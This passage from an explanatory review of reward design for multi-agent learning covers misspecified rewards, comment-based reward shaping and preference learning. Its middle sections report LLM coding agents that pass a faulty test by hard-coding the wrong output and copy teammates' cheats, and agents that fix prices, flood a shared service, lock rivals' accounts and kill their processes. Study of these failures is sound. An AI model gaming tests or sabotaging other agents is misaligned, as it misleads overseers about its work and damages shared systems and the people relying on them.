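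Most of the gain in search came from one of the four set-ups, a team of larger models with separate weights. With pooled statistics, the team learned never to call its search agent, and its accuracy was 28.0 percent. With separate statistics, it reached 43.8 percent, slightly better than a single agent's 42.1 percent. Separate statistics added between 1 and 2.4 points in the other three set-ups. The team had the same reward in both cases, so its low accuracy with pooled statistics was a failure of learning.

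### The agent that left its messages blank

Dividing up a shared score can also cause laziness. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns on a mathematics problem. A "meta-thinking" agent plans and monitors progress, and a "reasoning" agent is supposed to carry out the steps. The agents are rewarded only for a correct final answer. During training, the reasoning agent increasingly sent blank messages, or summarized or copied its partner's.

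Zhang and colleagues measured this by preventing the model from using a particular message and checking how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the reasoning agent's fell almost to zero as training went on. Accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of problems, fell slightly, from 75.0 to 74.4 percent. An instruction not to give trivial responses raised accuracy to 75.6 percent but left the reasoning agent less influential than before training.

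This looks like the lazy agent in Sunehag and colleagues' mazes, but Zhang and colleagues found a cause in the training formula. ReMA gives every turn in a conversation the same advantage, then divides by the number of turns so that long conversations don't dominate training. If two successful conversations earn the same reward but one takes two turns and the other takes six, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the first and 1/6 in the second. Training therefore reinforces each turn of the shorter conversation three times as strongly. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so this weighting favored them.

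Zhang and colleagues' equation gives each turn of a short failed attempt a larger penalty than each turn of a long one, although they say it penalizes short failed attempts less. The preference for short conversations must therefore come from the successful attempts.

They removed the division and added two signals. One rewards a message for its influence on what comes next, averaged over similar messages in different attempts. The other applies when the reasoning agent uses a new command to discard its earlier work and start again. It gives +1 if hiding the earlier work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 if it does the opposite. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the full method and of versions without one of the changes.

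| Version | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| Still dividing by the number of turns | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| No reward for influence | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| No reward for restarting | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |

Every change helped, though some of the tests are small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the drop from 20.0 to 13.3 percent amounts to two problems. Across seven tests, the full method averaged 58.4 percent, against 52.0 for ReMA and 55.1 for a single agent trained with GRPO. The better pair would have earned more of ReMA's original reward, so the lazy pair had failed to learn.

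The influence signal is also a hand-written reward, and it creates a new risk that an agent could earn the reward without helping, since a misleading message can strongly affect the next one. The reward still depends on the final answer, which limits the incentive to mislead, and accuracy did rise in these tests.

### When the test is wrong

The mathematics teams had a reliable grader, because the problems had known answers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what agents do when a test is faulty. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. Agents were told not to alter or bypass the tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to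 pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six models, fixing the design and analysis in advance. In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' programs. The record labeled each program "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. The rates below all come from gpt-5.6-luna, the model used for about 80 percent of the agents.

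| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, with an empty record | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| An accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A cheat in the record after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| In a network, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

The 33 percent is surprising because those agents had not yet seen anyone cheat. Vaid traced it to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

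Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96 to 68 percent. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Every honest program failed, so even a rejected cheat may have been the only working example an agent saw. Agents that saw six honest teammates fail cheated 14 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent when the record was empty.

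Warnings worked best before a cheat was labelled as accepted. When one agent posted a message about the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of its teammates copied a cheat with no label, but 82 percent copied one labelled as accepted.

In the network experiment, Vaid connected 256 agents so that each saw the work of six neighbours, with no labels, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 percent. The cheating did not carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. It did carry over in a separate experiment with pairs of problems in one conversation, where 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

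Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. These differences between models may depend on the setting, because Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

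Vaid kept the agents' weights fixed, and a label of "accepted" earned them no points, so the experiments show how agents treat a faulty check, not how they learn from a reward.

Using the same test as a reward would also reinforce cheating. Suppose a program earns 1 for passing every visible test and 0 otherwise, and one of eight attempts passes by cheating while the seven honest attempts fail. Under GRPO, the cheat would have an advantage of +2.65 and each honest attempt −0.38, so training would make the cheat more likely and honest work less likely. The rarer the cheat, the larger its advantage would be. Vaid recommends accepting a program only if it also passes hidden tests. Using that rule as the reward would remove the incentive for this particular cheat, as long as the hidden tests were correct.

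### Coordination failures in Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams that had problems even though no test was faulty. These agents also worked from instructions and did not learn from a reward during the experiments. But an instruction sets a goal, and if the bad behaviour served that goal, a reward for the same goal would encourage it too.

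The clearest case is pricing, where the agents' goal itself favoured high prices, as it did for Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms. Between three and eight agents sold the same product at the same wholesale cost, each with the goal of maximizing its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny on a public list.

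Individual goals can also explain how agents behaved when they had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. Each agent had a reason to send requests more often than the others, just as each picker in Harvest had a reason to take the last apple. Without a way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

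In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. They could not all succeed. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

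The conflicting goals gave the agents something to fight over, but how the fights ended varied by model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, often after the agents had explained their instructions to each other. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended.

Conflicting goals can't explain the failures in one group decision task, because all four agents had the same goal. They could talk to each other, and they had to choose the better of two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while other facts, each known to only one agent, favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, but groups of other models managed only 17 to 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. A team reward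 for the correct choice would have been well specified, but the agents would still have had to learn to mention what only they knew and to take a lone dissenter seriously.

Other failures happened because the agents were so similar. When 30 copies of one model started building a game together, 18 of them each independently created a separate version of the code and named it "mvp-game-loop". None had anything to gain from choosing the same name.

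The game-building teams also show how hard it would be to reward coordination directly. An obvious measure is the share of proposed code changes that the team merges into the main program. In teams of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively and merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. A reward for merged changes would have encouraged this separation, since it avoids conflicts. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes. Whichever model built them, the games were bad, with confusing controls and a pace too fast or slow for human players. Measuring merged changes or file sharing would not have detected these faults.

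## Using people's comments to change the reward

People often find it easier to criticize behaviour they can see than to write a rule for it beforehand. For example, anyone who played one of the games that Anthropic's agents built would have noticed the confusing controls within minutes. Some researchers therefore have a person watch the agents partway through training, then turn that person's comments into new reward terms.

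### Thirty experts and four numbers

Experts often write the wrong reward function even for tiny tasks. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners and found 92 percent had used trial and error to design their latest reward. They then watched 30 people work on a small task for an hour each. Most were PhD students, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning.

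In the task, Hungry Thirsty, one agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. (The first 12 participants struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers shrank it.) The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. The designer chooses four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. One participant chose these:

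| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The reward is highest in the best state and lowest in the worst, but the best policy under it is to stand at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on this grid, and the agent happens not to get thirsty on the way. It walks to the food for nine steps at 0.3, eats for about ten steps at 1, and walks back thirsty for nine steps at −1, which adds up to 3.7. If it spends those 28 steps drinking, it gets 8.4.

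This participant had scored each state separately and hadn't considered how the scores add up over an episode. Booth and colleagues heard the same kind of reasoning from 83 percent of the participants and consider it the main cause of the faulty rewards. Only 30 percent mentioned totals. One expert remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still chose a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

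The researchers counted a reward as valid if its best policy kept the agent fed for as many steps as the best policy under a plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid. Only 14 were valid in every layout, so 53 percent of the experts had misspecified a task that involved only four numbers. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward, so shaping was unnecessary, but 97 percent of the participants added it.

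Trial and error can also fit a reward to one learning algorithm. In separate experiments, agents trained on the same reward function scored 232,055 with an algorithm called DDQN and 107 with another called A2C. Over 5,000 training episodes, that is about 46 steps without hunger per episode with DDQN and almost none with A2C. Booth and colleagues chose this reward function because the gap was so large. In 30 further runs, the gap narrowed but remained large, at roughly 139,000 against 15,000. They also ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did while learning from them. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking.

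The experts' rewards showed signs of this overfitting. Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout, 15 had abandoned another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is loose because a reward can fail it by doing much worse under just one algorithm. When the researchers compared averages over all three, the count was 11 of 24.

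Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the task and one tuned to help a particular algorithm learn. Kurach and colleagues did something similar in football when they trained agents on the CHECKPOINT reward and judged them on goals. Booth and colleagues studied only one small task with a single agent. With several agents, each agent's total reward also depends on what the others do, so it is probably harder to predict.

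### Checking a reward against a ranking

Designers usually find such mistakes by training an agent and looking at what it does, which is slow. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a check that needs no training. A person who knows the task ranks some examples of behaviour, and the designer compares this ranking with the one implied by the reward. Their measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is

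σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)],

where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ counts pairs that tie only for the person. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Their example is a car that can drive safely, stay parked or crash.

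| Behaviour | Return | Rank by return | Likely human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe nine times in ten, otherwise a crash | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four behaviours make six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. It is fairly high even though the rankings disagree on whether a car that crashes on every tenth trip is better than a parked one. The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, so a designer also needs to look at which pairs the rankings disagree on. Raising the crash penalty above 90 would put the parked car ahead and bring the coefficient to 1.

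Potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient when the behaviours being compared start from the same situations and run indefinitely. If it did, a harmless shaping term could make a good reward look bad.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the measure with 11 practitioners, again using Hungry Thirsty. Each participant saw an expert's ranking of 12 episodes and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. Participants chose the one that trained better agents 65 percent of the time without the coefficient, 93 percent with it, and 95 percent with both the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the mental workload 3.19 on average without the coefficient, 1.96 with it, and 1.83 when the plot was added.

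The expert ranking given to these participants was unusually reliable because the researchers had generated it from the task's true score. A real expert might rank episodes inconsistently or overlook something, and the coefficient would then be higher for the wrong reward. Participants also tended to finish sooner with the coefficient, but that difference could be due to chance, and the measured times didn't include producing a ranking.

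Choosing between two finished rewards is also much easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. All of them could see the returns for pairs of example landings, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other five. With such small groups, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even with the coefficient, the six adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. The researchers then had an algorithm learn the reward from pairwise preferences.

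### The red chef and the onion

In M3HF, Wang and colleagues keep the hand-written reward and let a person add to it during training. Three agents have to make a salad in a kitchen of 7 × 7 squares, and each sees only the 5 × 5 area around it. They aren't given the recipe, and they must fetch the vegetables, chop them, combine them on one plate and carry the plate to a delivery counter.

The penalty for delivering the wrong food is 50 points in the main text but 5 in the appendix, which lists the whole reward. The appendix also lists 10 points for chopping a vegetable, 200 for delivering the right salad and a deduction of 0.1 per step. With the appendix's figures, a team that chops three vegetables and delivers the salad after 100 steps gets 30 + 200 − 10 = 220 points, while a team that does nothing for the full 200 steps gets −20.

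Training stops for comments at most five times. Each round has four stages:

1. The agents train for 200 iterations of 25 episodes, or 5,000 episodes in all.
2. A person watches a video of them and writes a comment.
3. A language model, GPT-4o, works out which agents the comment is about. It then picks a template for a reward term and fills in the details.
4. The new term joins the reward of each agent concerned, with a weight that depends partly on how training goes afterwards.

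The templates cover things such as the distance between two objects, performing a particular action, an object reaching a particular state, and time taken. The model can also combine them. In Wang and colleagues' example, the person writes that the red chef should be responsible for getting the onion. The model chooses the distance template and produces

R = −‖position of agent 1 − position of onion‖,

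where agent 1 is the red chef. If the chef is three squares across and four squares down from the onion, the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the term gives −5. One square closer in the longer direction, it gives about −4.24. The chef now has a reason to approach the onion at every step, long before anyone has made a salad.

The formula captures only part of the comment. A chef standing next to the onion with empty hands already gets close to the maximum of 0, so the incentive to pick it up and chop it has to come from the original reward. If another chef carries the onion away, the term rewards the red chef for following. It also doesn't discourage the other two from fetching the onion themselves, which the person presumably wanted to prevent. The term isn't potential-based, because it rewards the distance itself.

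The model can also assign a comment to the wrong agent. The prompt in Wang and colleagues' appendix lists the green chef as agent 1 and the rose-coloured one as agent 2, but its sample answer numbers the agents from 0. Mixing up the agents would still produce a readable reward, but for the wrong chef.

### How much a comment counts

After the first comment, an agent has two reward terms. The original starts with a weight of 1 and the new one with 1/2. Wang and colleagues multiply the older weight by a decay factor α, then rescale both weights so that they add up to 1. If α is 0.9, the original term gets a weight of 0.9/1.4 ≈ 0.64 and the new one gets 0.5/1.4 ≈ 0.36.

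A comment can outweigh the task at these weights. The salad adds 0.64 × 200 = 128 points, while staying four squares from the onion for a whole episode subtracts 0.36 × 4 × 200 = 288 from the red chef's reward. To guard against this, the researchers train the agents again and then measure their performance on the original reward alone. If performance has risen, they increase the newest comment's weight by a small amount β; otherwise, they reduce it by β, stopping at 0.

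The decay also applies to the original reward. The formula as printed shrinks the oldest terms fastest, and the original reward is the oldest. With α at 0.9 and no adjustments by β, its weight would fall to about 0.21 after four comments. The original reward would still determine which comments gain weight, but the agents would train mostly on the comments.

### Comments compared with fixed rewards

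Wang and colleagues tested parts of the method on the task of making a lettuce, onion and tomato salad in a kitchen where a partition forces the agents to pass things across.

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full method | 102.7 ± 10.8 |
| Model turns comments into terms, but results don't affect their weights | 68.7 ± 4.1 |
| Comments become rewards without the parsing step | 45.3 ± 5.2 |
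| Feedback only once, at the start of training | 43.1 ± 10.3 |

The comparison between repeated and one-off feedback is the most informative for reward design. A person who comments only at the start sees agents that can't do anything yet, so they can't know that two of them will later block the counter. The two versions differ in both the amount and timing of feedback, so the gap of about 60 points could come from either. All the experiments used three random seeds, which is few for a method whose results also depend on what somebody happened to write.

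In another test, the researchers wrote three extra rewards by hand and used an existing algorithm, IRAT, to combine them with the team's reward. Each column shows the average return after a different number of training iterations.

| Reward | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 19.2 | 23.1 | 23.2 | 27.4 |
| Extra for picking up or chopping any ingredient | 68.9 | 52.5 | 78.2 | 94.9 |
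| Extra for reaching a knife with an ingredient | 1.1 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 34.5 |
| Extra for chopping after reaching a knife | 10.8 | 17.3 | 21.3 | 33.8 |
| Comments (M3HF) | 164.8 | – | – | – |

The 164.8 is for the same kitchen and recipe as the 102.7 in the first table, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The lower figure may be an average over all of training. Each figure is safe to compare only with others in its own table.

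The researchers intended their third extra reward to come closest to ideal teamwork, but the crudest one did best by far. Agents receive it most often, so they have more to learn from early in training. The researchers also report that agents trained on the hand-written rewards coordinated badly, for example by crowding around the same object. A reward for picking up any ingredient encourages every agent to go for the nearest one, much as the foraging reward sent each agent towards the closest food. A person watching the video can assign the onion to one chef and the lettuce to another.

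Still, M3HF had the advantage that its reward changed after somebody had watched the agents, while the hand-written rewards stayed fixed from the start. That advantage has little to do with comments in plain language. Nearly all the practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey revised their rewards. A fairer comparison would have been with an engineer who watched the same videos, had the same number of pauses and edited the reward code directly. The results are good evidence for revising a reward after watching the agents, but they don't show that comments work better than editing the code.

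Wang and colleagues also tried the method on five-a-side football against the hard built-in bot. People watched the first minute of video, which covers 20 minutes of the match, and suggested, for example, that players run into space. The method beat the standard algorithms on most measures, including win rate. Advice to run forward is well suited to teams like Song and colleagues' five-a-side teams, which learned to keep the ball and never attack.

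### False praise and a weak guarantee

People sometimes give bad feedback. To test its effect, the researchers repeatedly told badly coordinated agents that they had made the salads successfully and had nothing to improve. These agents performed slightly worse than agents trained without comments.

False praise is a mild test, though, because it contains no request, so the language model has little to turn into a misleading reward. A confident instruction to do the wrong thing, such as telling all three chefs to stay by the onion, would be a much harder test of the weights.

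Wang and colleagues also prove that performance on the original reward can't fall more than a fixed amount δ below the level reached through helpful comments. The bound is very loose. With their discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 200 for the salad, δ can be thousands of points, while a well-played episode earns about 220.

The proof also assumes that the learning algorithm gets close to the best policy for any reward it receives. If that were true, the agents could have learned from the original reward without any comments. The football and kitchen experiments exist because this assumption often fails, so the trained agents' scores are better evidence than the theorem.

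When the researchers replaced the person with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that could watch the video, performance barely improved. The person had pointed out that the agents were using the wrong ingredients and needed to cut and mix them before serving. Gemini gave vaguer advice, such as to improve coordination, which is hard to translate into a formula. Gemini 1.5 Pro is a 2024 model, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

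### When the original reward is wrong

M3HF weights each comment by whether it raises the original reward. This suits the case Wang and colleagues start from, where the reward is correct but hard for agents to learn from, but it can't repair a reward that is wrong. Applied to the boat in CoastRunners, M3HF would have reduced the weight of a comment telling the boat to stop circling and finish the race, because following it would have lowered the score, and increased the weight of a comment about how to circle faster.

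If a method gave comments priority over the task, one careless remark could undo a reward that was working. *VORTEX* (2025) uses a language model to turn spoken or written preferences into shaping terms, but keeps the base reward so that the preferences don't override the main task. With either approach, the designer has to decide beforehand whether to trust the reward or the person when they conflict.

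Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, instead compare the robot's behaviour with the instruction. They work with single robots, and the comments come from a model, GPT-5, which watches videos of the trained robot. In one task, a simulated humanoid has to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. When the reward came from Eureka, which revises rewards using only training statistics, the robot threw the package to the target. The throw counted as a success, and the statistics didn't distinguish it from a push.

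Lee and colleagues' own system began with a similar fault. Its robot delivered the package every time after the first rounds, but by leaning on the box with its torso. GPT-5 detected from the video that the hands were hardly touching the box, and rewrote the reward so that moving the box forward earned points only while both hands were in contact. Over the following rounds, the robot's score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 out of 1. The success rate was already at its maximum, so a rule like M3HF's, applied to success alone, would have measured no improvement and reduced the weight of the change.

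Across four humanoid tasks, this system averaged 0.70 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, but its success rate was slightly lower. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, gave those scores, so they depend on how well it judges videos. The instruction also has to include what matters. If it had been only to get the package to the target, throwing the package would have been acceptable.

### Will plain language replace reward functions?

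Su and colleagues go much further, arguing that hand-written rewards for coordinating several agents are becoming obsolete and that people will state their goals in ordinary language instead. A phrase such as "collaborate efficiently" covers dividing up the work, handing things over smoothly and recovering from mistakes, and they think a weighted sum of a few measurements loses most of this. The phrase also stays the same however many robots there are.

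Su and colleagues' main evidence is Eureka, whose rewards beat those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 robotics tasks, with an average improvement of 52 percent. Those results are mostly for single agents, and they acknowledge that direct demonstrations with several agents are limited. Urgun and Gungor have since tested model-written rewards in Overcooked, where how credit was split between the chefs mattered a great deal. The package-throwing robot is another reason for care, because a generated reward can do very well on the measured task and still miss what the person asked for.

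Su and colleagues also list problems with their proposal. Language is ambiguous. An instruction to cooperate could mean sharing resources, keeping out of each other's way or actively helping, and different models may write quite different rewards from the same words. Gemini's advice to improve coordination was ambiguous in this way, while the comment about the red chef named one agent and one object. Only someone who has seen what is going wrong can be that specific, and writing such comments becomes laborious with hundreds of agents.

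Existing demonstrations involve about two to ten agents. Su and colleagues expect credit assignment to remain difficult in larger groups, even when goals are given in plain language. They also warn that changing the reward often could destabilize learning, since the agents are already adapting to each other. A language model may write a reward that looks plausible but encourages dangerous behavior, so they suggest safe templates, tests in simulation and human approval where mistakes would be serious.

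They propose five experiments to test their claims, but report no results from them. One would compare model-written and hand-written rewards on groups of 2 to 50 agents. Another would ask 60 people, some with no background in machine learning, to predict and correct agents' behaviour from either a short description or the reward code. This experiment would test M3HF's assumption that a person who can see a fault can also describe a useful correction.

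Su and colleagues expect a mixture in the near future, with language models drafting rewards and engineers refining them. M3HF is already such a mixture. The person commenting on the video doesn't need to program, but someone still had to choose the 200 points for a salad, write the templates and decide how much weight a comment should get.

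## Learning the reward from people's comparisons

In preference learning, people watch pairs of short videos and choose the one they prefer in each pair. A program then finds a reward function that fits their choices, so no one has to set numbers such as M3HF's 200 points for a salad.

### From choices to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this could work for single agents in simulated robotics and Atari games. Their method repeats four steps:

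1. The agent acts, and the program cuts clips of one or two seconds from its behaviour.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they can't compare them.
3. A neural network called a reward model learns to give each step a number, so that the preferred clips tend to have higher totals.
4. The agent trains on these numbers as if they were an ordinary reward, which produces new behaviour to compare.

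The third step needs a rule that connects totals to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If clips A and B have returns R_A and R_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))].

With returns of 3 and 2, this gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), so the person should prefer A about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 when the person chooses A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 when they choose B. If the person chooses A in 95 percent of such comparisons, widening the gap between the two returns from 1 to about 3 lowers the average loss.

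The prediction depends only on the difference between the returns, so returns of 103 and 102 give the same prediction as 3 and 2. Adding a constant to the reward for every step therefore doesn't change the predictions if the clips are equally long. But it can change what the agent does if episodes can end early, because a positive constant rewards the agent for prolonging the episode and a negative one rewards it for ending the episode.

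Christiano and colleagues hired contractors to make the comparisons, which took three to five seconds each and between 30 minutes and five hours per task. The contractors judged less than 1 percent of the agent's experience. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach behaviours such as a backflip, whose reward is hard to write by hand. Collecting comparisons throughout training also helped, because otherwise an agent can find behaviour that nobody has judged and the reward model overrates.

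### One total, several divisions

When a person compares videos of a team, their choices depend on what the whole team did, so the comparisons can determine the sum of the agents' rewards without determining how it is divided among them. Suppose the supplier in the divided Overcooked kitchen passes more onions in clip A than in clip B, and the cook puts them in the pot. Two reward models could assign the same total reward to each clip but divide it differently between the supplier and the cook.

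| | Clip A: supplier + cook | Clip B: supplier + cook | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 73% |
| Second model | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 73% |

No number of comparisons between these clips can show which model is right, because both models make the same predictions. The difference doesn't matter if the chefs train on the sum, but if each trains on its own share, the second model gives the supplier no reason to pass onions. In Urgun and Gungor's experiments, a supplier that received no credit largely stopped passing them.

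The comparisons also leave open how the reward is divided over time. A model that gives all 3 points at the last step of clip A fits the choice as well as one that spreads them over the whole clip. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that their reward models tended to produce isolated spikes, which are harder to learn from. They added a penalty for large changes in reward between neighbouring steps. This helped in some of their tasks, though in Overcooked the agents did just as well without it.

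### The comparisons have to include departures from the plan

Many of these methods learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. For a single agent, recordings that cover the best policy can be enough if the algorithm is cautious about anything they don't cover. Zhang and colleagues prove that covering a Nash equilibrium is not enough for several agents. Their counterexample uses two games, in which the row player wants a high payoff and the column player wants a low one.

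| Row's action | Column's action | Payoff in game 1 | Payoff in game 2 | In the recordings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

In game 1, action 1 is better for each player whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is for both to play 1. In game 2, the equilibrium is for both to play 2. The recordings include both equilibria, but these two outcomes have the same payoff in both games, so a judge comparing them would choose at random. The learner therefore can't tell which game it is in. If it guesses wrong, each player could gain 0.5 by switching actions while the other doesn't. Mixing the two actions equally is the safest choice, and even then each player could gain 0.25.

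The missing rows would distinguish the two games. If the row player keeps playing action 1 while the column player switches from action 1 to action 2, the row player's payoff rises by 0.5 in game 1 and falls by 0.5 in game 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone judging for the row player would prefer the new outcome 62 percent of the time in game 1 and 38 percent in game 2, so a modest number of comparisons would probably identify the game.

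Zhang and colleagues show that a condition they call unilateral coverage is sufficient. The recordings must include the equilibrium and, for each agent, what happens when that agent alone departs from it while the others keep to it. These departures determine whether something is an equilibrium. This is a much weaker requirement than covering every joint action. In the earlier example with seven agents, only 7 × 5 = 35 of the 279,936 joint actions are departures of this kind from an equilibrium in which each agent plays one fixed action. The proof assumes that rewards have a simple linear form, and it uses an algorithm too slow for practical use.

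According to *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), learning from ordinary rewards requires enough examples of how actions change the state, and learning from preferences also requires enough variety in the differences between the paired clips. If the cook does the same thing in both clips of every pair, that action cancels out of the comparison, so its reward remains unknown however often the action appears.

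Zhang and colleagues tested coverage with a practical algorithm in several games, including Overcooked. They made four datasets, each with 960 recordings from a different mixture of types of play. One type paired an expert agent with a less skilled partner.

| Both expert | One less skilled | Both less skilled | Both random | Average return in Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 238.9 ± 3.5 |
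| 50% | 25% | – | 25% | 221.8 ± 26.7 |
| 75% | – | – | 25% | 35.3 ± 55.2 |
| 100% | – | – | – | 3.4 ± 7.2 |

The second and third datasets differ in only a quarter of their recordings, but replacing expert play with play in which one agent was weaker raised the return more than sixfold. A reward model trained only on comparisons between experts can also base its rewards on irrelevant habits they share, such as a fixed opening move. The benefit depended on the task, though. In a chasing game that required precise movement, the share of expert play mattered more than variety.

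The comparisons came from the game's own returns, with choices drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, so the errors in them exactly matched the reward model's assumptions. The agents also got a bonus for staying close to the recorded behaviour. Without it, their return in Overcooked was 0, even with the most varied dataset. The learned reward was therefore useful only near the recorded behaviour.

### Comparing the team or each agent

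Three recent methods address these problems differently. *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) has a judge compare the behavior of the whole team and does not use a separate reward model. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAGPIE, which has a separate judge for each agent. Liu and colleagues apply preference learning to the language-model teams whose hand-written rewards were described earlier, and test it with and without a reward model.

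| Method | What the judge compares | Who judged in the experiments | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-MAPL, by Bui and colleagues | The team's behaviour | A rule based on the quality of the recordings, or GPT-4o | 1,000 or 2,000 per task |
| MAGPIE, by Mu and colleagues | One agent's contribution | Hand-written rules for each role | 300 per agent in each round |
| Language-model teams, by Liu and colleagues | The team's solution | The hand-written reward | 80 per task |

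None of the three used human judges. Bui and colleagues write that no human-labelled preference datasets existed for multi-agent reinforcement learning. The experiments can show whether comparisons contain enough information to train a team, but not whether people would give good ones.

The comparisons in MAGPIE are easier for people to make than those in the other two. A person watching a large team may not know how to weigh a good attack against a poor defence, but someone who watches only the defender can judge the defending. MAGPIE fits a separate reward model to each judge's choices, adds the models' outputs and trains the team on the sum with QMIX. The sum is monotonic, meaning the team's reward rises whenever one agent's reward rises and the others stay the same.

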